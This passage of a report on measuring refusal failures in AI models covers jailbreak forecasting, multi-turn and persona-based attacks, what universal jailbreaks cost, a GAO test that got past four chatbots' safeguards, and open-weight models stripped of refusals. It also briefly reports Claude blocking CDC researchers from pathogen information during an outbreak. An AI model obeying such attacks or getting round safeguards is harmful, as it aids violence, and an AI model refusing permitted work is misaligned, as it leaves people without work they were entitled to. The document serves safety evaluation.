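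With a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries, n | Q(n) | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
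| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that someone with 100,000 queries would have one that works about once in 60 tries. (The real method draws its line through ten points, not two.)

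Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by sampling would take millions of responses per query. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by choosing one harmful answer and calculating its probability from the model's scores for each word fragment. This is fast, but it misses every other wording of the same answer. They also calculated the probability of a key word within that answer, given the words before it. These probabilities are higher, but an attacker could exploit them only by writing the beginning of the model's reply, which not every service allows.

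### How good the forecasts are

The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each one, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information, and the researchers removed any query that already contained the key word. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the real results.

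The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and extends it. It therefore predicts the extreme queries mostly from ordinary ones, while the tail method uses only the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
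| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Measured as plain differences between probabilities, however, the average errors were all below two percentage points. Most of the large errors were therefore probably between two very small numbers, such as one in a billion and one in a million, which would matter little to a developer worried about reliable jailbreaks.

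Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the tail method's average error on worst-query risk by 0.68 powers of ten, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08. For behaviour frequency, the extra data raised the log-normal method's error from 3.3 to 4.0. A likely explanation is that more ordinary queries help estimate the middle of the bell curve more precisely but don't correct its shape at the upper end.

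For safety, how often forecasts are too low may matter more than their average error, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. An unbiased method would underestimate risk half the time. The tail method did so 34% of the time, so its errors were more often on the cautious side, whereas SABER, which predicts the effect of retries, usually underestimated risk.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is closer to a real refusal failure. They sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). Assuming that the most effective query in the test would remain the most effective gave an average error of about a factor of three (0.47 powers of ten). The method also predicted 75% of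 the cases where no test query worked more than half the time but a later one did.

The forecasts can also help a safety tester or an attacker search for the best prompt. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who can have either a cheap AI model write many queries or an expensive one write far fewer. Using the forecasts, the tester would pick the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

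All of this requires the top ten queries in the test to resemble the start of the tail that leads to the worst ones. The example with 1,000 prompts shows how that can fail. If a test contains only prompts from the weak group, every score is the same, and the data give no sign of a separate group that works half the time. Real elicitation probabilities seem to spread out more smoothly, at least for queries that one AI model wrote from one set of instructions, but queries from human attackers may fall into more distinct groups.

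### Attackers who adapt

The most important assumption in these forecasts is that the later, more numerous queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that real adversaries may adjust their queries in response to the model.

An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by using earlier failures to change the next attempt. Suppose the attacker in the first example works out what the ten good prompts have in common and writes a new set in which one prompt in ten works half the time. The average success rate rises from 0.51% to 5%, and the first success comes after about 20 attempts instead of 196. A forecast based on the original prompts would not account for any of this increase.

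*Proprietary Problems* (2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, gives some idea of how much adaptation can matter. It compares single prompts with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can read each reply and adjust the next message. Conley and Chang tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows nine of the models.

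| Model | Single prompts, ASR | Multi-turn attacks, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

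On single prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe. Under multi-turn attack, GPT-5.4 fails about nine times as often as it does on single prompts, and more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have no reason to expect this.

The three Amazon models showed the opposite pattern, failing more often on single prompts than in multi-turn conversations. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models, though its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is small enough to be chance. Conley and Chang don't establish why. The choice of prompts may explain it, because Cisco deliberately included single prompts with high attack success rates. A model could be weak against those prompt templates and still resist attacks well in a conversation.

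The choice of requests may also explain part of the gap for the other models. The multi-turn test had only about 466 attacks per model, so it didn't repeat all 2,006 single prompts with follow-up messages. The study is good evidence that a single-prompt score doesn't predict how well a model will resist attacks over a conversation, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap comes from adaptation alone.

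Cisco counted about 4.8 attacks in each conversation and calculated the multi-turn rate per attack. If that rate is 25%, the share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher.

The results also suggest why attackers benefit from trying several approaches. Conley and Chang grouped the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, each strategy succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time. But for every strategy, the success rates on the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. A strategy's average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of its success against a particular model, and an attacker learns more by testing that model directly.

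Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies often add to a finished product, so these figures are not residual failure rates. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Chang said that such additions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The tests also covered much milder subjects than weapons, including profanity and specialised advice. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) links the 88% to questions about biological weapons in its headline, but that figure matches the top of Cisco's range for all subjects combined.

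### The user's stated purpose

An attacker can sometimes get a usable response by changing the reason given for a request, without a long conversation. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation that works against terrorist activity online, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make and published the results in October 2026. According to The National, users who said they were terrorists and intended to commit an atrocity got a usable response just under 2% of the time, while users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time, 8.9 times as often.

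If attempts were independent and each persona's success rate stayed constant, a self-declared terrorist would need about 36 attempts for an even chance of a usable answer, and a self-declared researcher about four. A benchmark of only openly malicious prompts would accurately measure the terrorist's success rate but greatly underestimate the researcher's, and a real attacker would choose to pose as a researcher.

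News reports differ on which models the ninefold figure covers. The National doesn't limit it to particular models, while Entrevue's *Terrorism* (2026) ties the lower rate to the best-known commercial models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) describes a gap of more than seven to eight times for an open-weight model. The reports agree on the direction and rough size of the gap, but the exact ratio may not hold for any particular model.

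An earlier pilot by the same organisation found a smaller gap. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) reports that presenting an identical request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42% across 27 models. Two of those models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Including them raised both overall rates and reduced the ratio between the rates. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the organisation's longer account of the pilot, explains that each test was a single question with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The difference therefore came from the stated purpose alone.

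The pilot also found that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. An attacker who wants one particular answer can change the wording of the request but not its topic, so the model's average refusal rate across topics is less relevant to them than its worst response to any wording of that request.

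A model that ignored users' stated purposes would have to refuse real researchers or help self-declared terrorists. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Responding to stated purposes is also a weakness, because the model usually can't check them, and someone who lies about being a researcher benefits as much as a real one.

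Tech Against Terrorism's pass mark is partly a worst-case measure. CBS News reports that a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refuses. About three in five models failed. A worst-case measure suits the threat better than an average because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs.

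But a test that allows no failures becomes harder to pass as it includes more requests. If all 627 requests counted, a model that gave a complete answer once in 1,000 requests would fail the test about 47% of the time. With 6,270 requests, it would fail 99.8% of the time. A pass or fail result therefore means little unless the reader knows how many requests the test included.

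## How one failure is reused and what it takes to cause harm

A refusal failure does no harm until someone acts on the model's answer. An attacker usually has to find a prompt that works, get it to work again, use it for the other questions the task raises, and then carry out the task. Other people may also start using the prompt. Attackers drop out at every stage because they run out of patience or money, the developer fixes the weakness, or the task is too hard even with the model's help.

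### From one answer to many

A failure that happens by chance gives an attacker one answer. If a model helps in 1% of attempts whatever the wording, the attacker needs about 100 attempts for each new question. With a jailbreak, the attacker can keep the wording and change the question. Repeating a prompt that has just worked is an easy way to tell a jailbreak from luck, as in the example of the 1,000 prompts.

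A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with most of the leading developers, Davies links the term to harmful processes that need many exchanges with a model, rather than a single toxic reply.

Searching for a universal jailbreak saves attempts only for someone who wants more than a few answers. Suppose that finding and confirming one takes 1,300 attempts, and that it then works on three quarters of requests. Getting 75 answers takes about 1,400 attempts, compared with 7,500 for someone who keeps retrying with a 1% chance of success each time. Getting five answers takes only about 500 attempts by retrying, but more than 1,300 with the search. The two approaches take the same number of attempts at about 13 answers.

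### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured this cost by testing four leading models on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It ran 1,500 attacks on each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random from known techniques, and one experienced tester put together the other 500.

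To save resources, the researchers tested the attacks in three rounds instead of running every attack on every request. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and they then ran the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of a domain's requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
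|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, counting both random attacks and an expert's. On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, and they succeeded mostly where the random ones did, so experience seems to have made attacks on the same weak points more reliable. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

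Repeating a request without a jailbreak achieved much less. Timm and colleagues also sent each plain request ten times, to imitate someone who keeps asking. For almost every chemical and explosives request, no model helped. The experts who reviewed the test set had disagreed most about what was harmful in these two categories.

Newer models were not always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

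### How the researchers worked out the price

The averages in the table come from dividing what FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to reach the first. That attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to make sure that it is reliable. A sample of 103 is just large enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger. The estimate is

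cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × M × R

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the quick test, M is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through before one proves universal, and R corrects for near-duplicates. R is 1 if the successful attacks are all different. It rises if they are variants of one idea, because an attacker who hasn't hit on that idea has fewer other ways in.

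If each attempt costs five cents, 5% of candidates pass a quick test, and one in every 100 different candidates is a universal jailbreak, the attacker makes about 12.75 attempts per candidate and the search costs about $64. Without the quick test, it would cost $515. Most of the saving comes from giving up early on attacks that don't work.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
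| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | none found | none found |

These estimates are higher than the headline averages, partly because the attacker needs a jailbreak for one particular domain instead of any of the five. The choice of method can even reverse the ranking of domains by cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI gives $24 for cyber on Grok and calls it the model's weakest domain, but in the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded. This is probably because $24 is a simple average and many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates. FAR.AI also wrote there that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every domain, which overstates the result because neither kind of search found a universal jailbreak for biology.

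### How far to trust the hundredfold gap

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks work, and $14,200 is the average cost of a search at that success rate. Timm and colleagues give the same bound with and without the quick test, although the test makes the search on Grok and Gemini roughly five to eleven times cheaper. Without the quick test, a jailbreak for one domain costs between $719 and $954 on Grok, and the gap to the strongest models is at least 15-fold. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gap, because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

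The automated judge probably missed some jailbreaks. The researchers labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the judge missed successes at that rate everywhere, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true counts for Grok and Gemini could therefore be a good deal higher. The zeros look more reliable, since the researchers found no successful attacks in a random check of 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both older models.

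The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues note can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They used only attacks fixed in advance because adaptive ones take far more resources to run. Even the strongest models have been jailbroken. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Davies reported that his team had broken every frontier model it tested, though this took much more effort as safeguards improved. He also found that a model's general ability predicted only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributed the improvement in safeguards to developers' investment.

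The dollar prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to build something similar or work by hand, so the prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### Sharing and repair

Once someone has found a jailbreak, sharing it takes almost no effort. If 1,000 people each use a shared jailbreak for ten requests and it works three quarters of the time, that one discovery produces 7,500 refusal failures. That is more than six times the 1,200 a week in the ChatGPT example.

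Sharing a jailbreak also means it stops working sooner, because a developer that sees the prompt circulating can block it for everyone who uses the hosted model. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. Blocking one prompt stops people who copy and paste it, but someone who understands why it worked may be able to write another.

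When the stakes are high, a developer can respond to a newly discovered jailbreak within weeks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that got the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were US citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did.

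That repair took less than three weeks, but it depended on someone telling the developer or the government. A criminal who keeps a jailbreak private reaches fewer people with it but may be able to use it longer. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### Tasks that need several answers

Many harmful tasks need more than one answer, which helps the defender. If a task needs k answers, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attacker makes N attempts at each answer, the chance of getting all of them is

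[1 − (1 − p)^N]^k

The table uses ten answers and a 5% chance per attempt, and assumes that attempts are independent.

| Attempts per answer | Chance of getting a given answer | Chance of getting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10 | 40% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 92% | 45% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 94% |

A 5% failure rate gives almost complete protection if an attacker tries each request only once, but fifty attempts at each request remove most of that protection and take at most 500 messages in total.

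If a universal jailbreak works on a fixed 75% of requests, repeating it doesn't help with the rest, and the chance that it covers all ten requests an attacker needs answered is only 5.6%. Adding a second jailbreak that works on an unrelated 75% raises the chance to 52%, and a third raises it to 85%. The risk therefore depends on how many different jailbreaks a model has, as well as on how hard the first is to find.

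In real tasks, some answers are harder to get than others. If two of the ten answers have a 0.1% chance per attempt instead of 5%, the chance of completing the set with 50 attempts at each answer falls from 45% to about one in 800. A developer can therefore get a lot of protection by guarding a few indispensable steps very well, provided that it knows which they are and the attacker can't find them elsewhere. An attacker who already knows half the answers, or can look them up, needs only five from the model and has a 67% chance of getting them all if each has the original 5% chance per attempt.

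Wrong answers are harder for an attacker to deal with than refusals, because a refusal is obvious and the attacker can try again, but a novice may not notice a mistake. If each of ten answers is correct 90% of the time, all ten are correct only 35% of the time. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate. They cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, and newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

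### A government test of the whole chain

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public programmes for Congress, tried to get attack plans rather than single answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They did not tell the developers. They gave two of the platforms a mass-casualty scenario and the other two an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals, removed information and suspended accounts, but that the investigators got round them and obtained usable plans from each platform in under 12 hours.

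OpenAI's figures show how few failures this can take. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that OpenAI judged three of them, or 0.9%, to have fallen short of its policies. That isn't a residual failure rate, because many of the prompts were probably harmless on their own, and GAO might have counted more failures. GAO still concluded that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack.

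GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and called them largely viable. They contained mistakes, including an inaccurate map and a date that didn't match the event. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the rest.

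GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test captured only one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. GAO did not test every instruction, and it said that the success of a real attack would depend on more than the information supplied. The time needed could also vary with the topic and the user's experience. The test is good evidence that skilled people could get past the safeguards of all four products, but it doesn't show what share of people would succeed.

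All four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. OpenAI replayed the requests on the newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, including on the prompts behind the three failures, but nobody outside the company has verified this. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said the investigators' paid US accounts counted as lower risk than free or foreign ones. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results.

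Monitoring after the fact did little to stop the investigators. One company suspended an account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### Uplift

Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had not compared the results with what the same people could have done without AI. GAO said the information wasn't new, and that the platforms contributed by turning it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It acknowledged that a controlled comparison with ordinary search would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

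Refusal failure rates don't measure uplift, which is how much a model's help adds to what a person could do without it. A study could measure uplift by giving two similar groups the same task, one with only a search engine and the other with the model as well. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second produced a workable plan, the uplift would be 10 percentage points. The 20% who would have succeeded without the model might also have got disallowed answers from it, and a tester would count those as refusal failures even though they didn't change who succeeded. Speed matters too, because someone who needs months to produce a plan has more time to lose interest or attract attention.

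Some researchers use "uplift" to describe a model's answers rather than its effect on people. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism reports that almost a third of the responses in its pilot gave "meaningful uplift". According to CBS News, the group's later benchmark scores whether a model provides what a user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic tries to estimate uplift from real cases of misuse. This comes closer to measuring the effect on people, but nobody can observe how the same people would have done without the model.

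Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using major AI systems since 2023 to make the group's operations more effective. Such accounts are hard to check, and according to the article, none of these uses has reached the level of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. Some of the requests would have looked harmless on their own, so a model can contribute to violence without any refusal failure, and a lower failure rate would not prevent that.

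### When attackers change models

An attacker who is refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI argues that the safety of the whole market therefore depends heavily on its weakest models. Suppose four models could help equally well with a task, and an attacker's chances of getting that help from each are 60%, 20%, 2% and 2%. The table gives the chance that at least one model helps an attacker who tries all four, if the outcomes are independent.

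| Change | Chance of help from at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3% |
| One of the 2% models becomes perfect | 68.6% |
| The weakest model's rate falls from 60% to 30% | 46.2% |

Perfecting an already strong model achieves almost nothing here, while halving the weakest model's rate prevents about a third of the successes.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-authored a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, predicted in an October 2026 interview that a very large incident would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He thinks a developer that uses every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly secure. He estimated that training away an open-weight model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most.

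Many attackers wouldn't have to do this themselves. Casper said that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, finds about 15,000 that users have already stripped of refusals. Tech Against Terrorism, presumably using a broader search, counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. It also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after such a change, and according to CBS News, the model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3.

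Unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed models on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation. The difference hardly matters for a determined attacker, who can download a version without refusals.

The substitution argument is weaker when the alternative models are less capable. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task without a mistake in 35% of cases, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time does so in only 3%. An attacker who switches to a weaker model may therefore fail at the task even if the model answers every request. According to WDBO, a US broadcaster, Anthropic similarly gave its older models looser safeguards because they could do less to help a sophisticated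 user with dangerous biology. WDBO also reports that the misuse cases in the company's September report involved these older models, with one exception. This pattern fits substitution, but it is weak evidence that the newer models' safeguards drove people away, because those models had been public for only a few months.

Not every attacker keeps looking after a refusal. Suppose that people first try a well-known model that helps 20% of the time and, if it refuses, move to one that helps 60% of the time. If everyone moves on, lowering the first model's rate to 2% cuts overall success from 68% to 61%. If half of them give up after the first refusal, it cuts success from 44% to 31%.

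A low failure rate therefore matters most when a model has a dangerous ability that no other available model has. Casper estimated that open-weight models stay about six months behind the best closed ones, so the protection is temporary. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, better refusals on the closed model mainly stop people who wouldn't bother to switch.

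## How to measure a failure rate close to zero

If a tester sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The result only sets an upper limit on the true rate, and more independent attempts without a failure lower that limit. The limit is informative only to the extent that the judge recognises failures and the test resembles the use that matters.

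### The rule of three

As in the calculation for retries, n independent attempts with the same chance p of a refusal failure all end in refusals with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 300 attempts all end in refusals only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 attempts can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

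(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, and stated it for groups of more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula, which works for smaller groups and other confidence levels. For large n, the bound is about 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

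| Attempts, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs about 474,000 attempts and has to decide this before starting.

A model's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, the model has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 attempts without a failure. For a 90% chance, the rate would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million.

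### An upper bound is not a best guess

After 3,000 refusals with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the 120,000 disallowed requests a week in the ChatGPT example would lead to 120 failures, but the true number is probably lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. They recommend Bayesian statistics, which combines the test result with what the tester believed beforehand.

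A tester who first assumed that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely would now estimate the rate at about 1 in 3,000, or 40 failures a week. Another common starting assumption gives 20 failures a week. If earlier versions of the model had failed once in 10,000 attempts and the tester gave that evidence full weight, the estimate would be 1 in 13,000, or about nine failures a week.

These estimates are suitable for a developer planning how many reviewers to hire. They are less suitable for convincing an outsider that a model is safe, because they depend on the starting assumption. Evidence from earlier versions also loses its value when attackers invent new methods.

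### When testers find a few failures

With one or more failures, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they calculate directly from the binomial distribution. If x of n attempts fail, the upper limit U is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit L is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance:

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(n − k) = 2.5%

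Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(n − k) = 2.5%

Statistical software solves both equations. The table shows the results for 3,000 attempts.

| Failures in 3,000 attempts | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.16% to 0.61% |

With zero failures, the upper limit here is 0.12%, compared with 0.10% under the rule of three, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The true rate can't be below the lower limit of zero, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. A report should state which convention it uses.

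In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to each of eight open-weight models, both as plain requests and with jailbreaks. The failure rate for plain requests about violent crime was 1.56%, or three of 192 responses, which gives an interval from 0.3% to 4.5%.

The benchmark's top grade requires a failure rate of 0.1% or less. On the plain requests, a model earns this grade only if it has no failures, because one failure in 264 is 0.38%. Even then, the upper bound on its true failure rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the threshold.

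### What a clean result doesn't cover

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises doctors who see no side effects in a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to jailbreak tests. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random attacks on each of its two strongest models, and all of them failed. This shows only that at most about 0.3% of the attacks from its own generator work on those models.

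A failure rate of 0.3% can still leave many working attacks. Timm and colleagues calculated that their building blocks could form more than 100 million attacks. If their generator picked each one equally often, 300,000 of them could work even if the test found none.

The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who searches differently from the tester, even if the tester's result is correct. Suppose an attack consists of six choices with ten options each, and only one of the million combinations works. A random search takes a million attempts on average, and a test of 1,000 random attacks has a 0.1% chance of finding the one that works. But if the model's replies show the attacker when a single choice is right, the attacker can find the right options one choice at a time, in at most 60 attempts.

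More random attempts would lower the bound on the failure rate for prompts from the random generator, but they wouldn't measure how often a skilled attacker succeeds. Extreme-value forecasting has the same limit. Testing against a skilled attacker requires someone to act as one, and the result applies to attackers with similar skill and budget.

### How judge errors swamp a small rate

Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses to harmful requests and 100 of them are refusal failures, a true rate of 0.1%. A judge catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe responses, or about 500. It therefore reports about 600 failures, six times the true number, even though it classifies 99.5% of the responses correctly.

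Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general relationship. If r is the true rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives a correction:

r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the exact reported rate is 0.5995%, and the correction recovers the truth: (0.5995% − 0.5%) / (100% − 0.5%) = 0.1%.

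But the correction only works if the tester knows f very precisely. If f is 0.4%, the same reported rate means a true rate of 0.2%. If f is 0.6%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. To measure an f of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the tester would need people to label about 19,000 safe responses.

Having people read the 600 flagged responses and throw out the false alarms takes much less work, but it doesn't find the failures the judge missed. If the judge missed a quarter of all failures, 25 would be among the more than 99,000 unflagged responses, and a reader would have to check about 4,000 responses on average to find one. Testers can instead estimate the share of failures the judge misses by running it on a separate set of known failures, provided those resemble the ones they are looking for.

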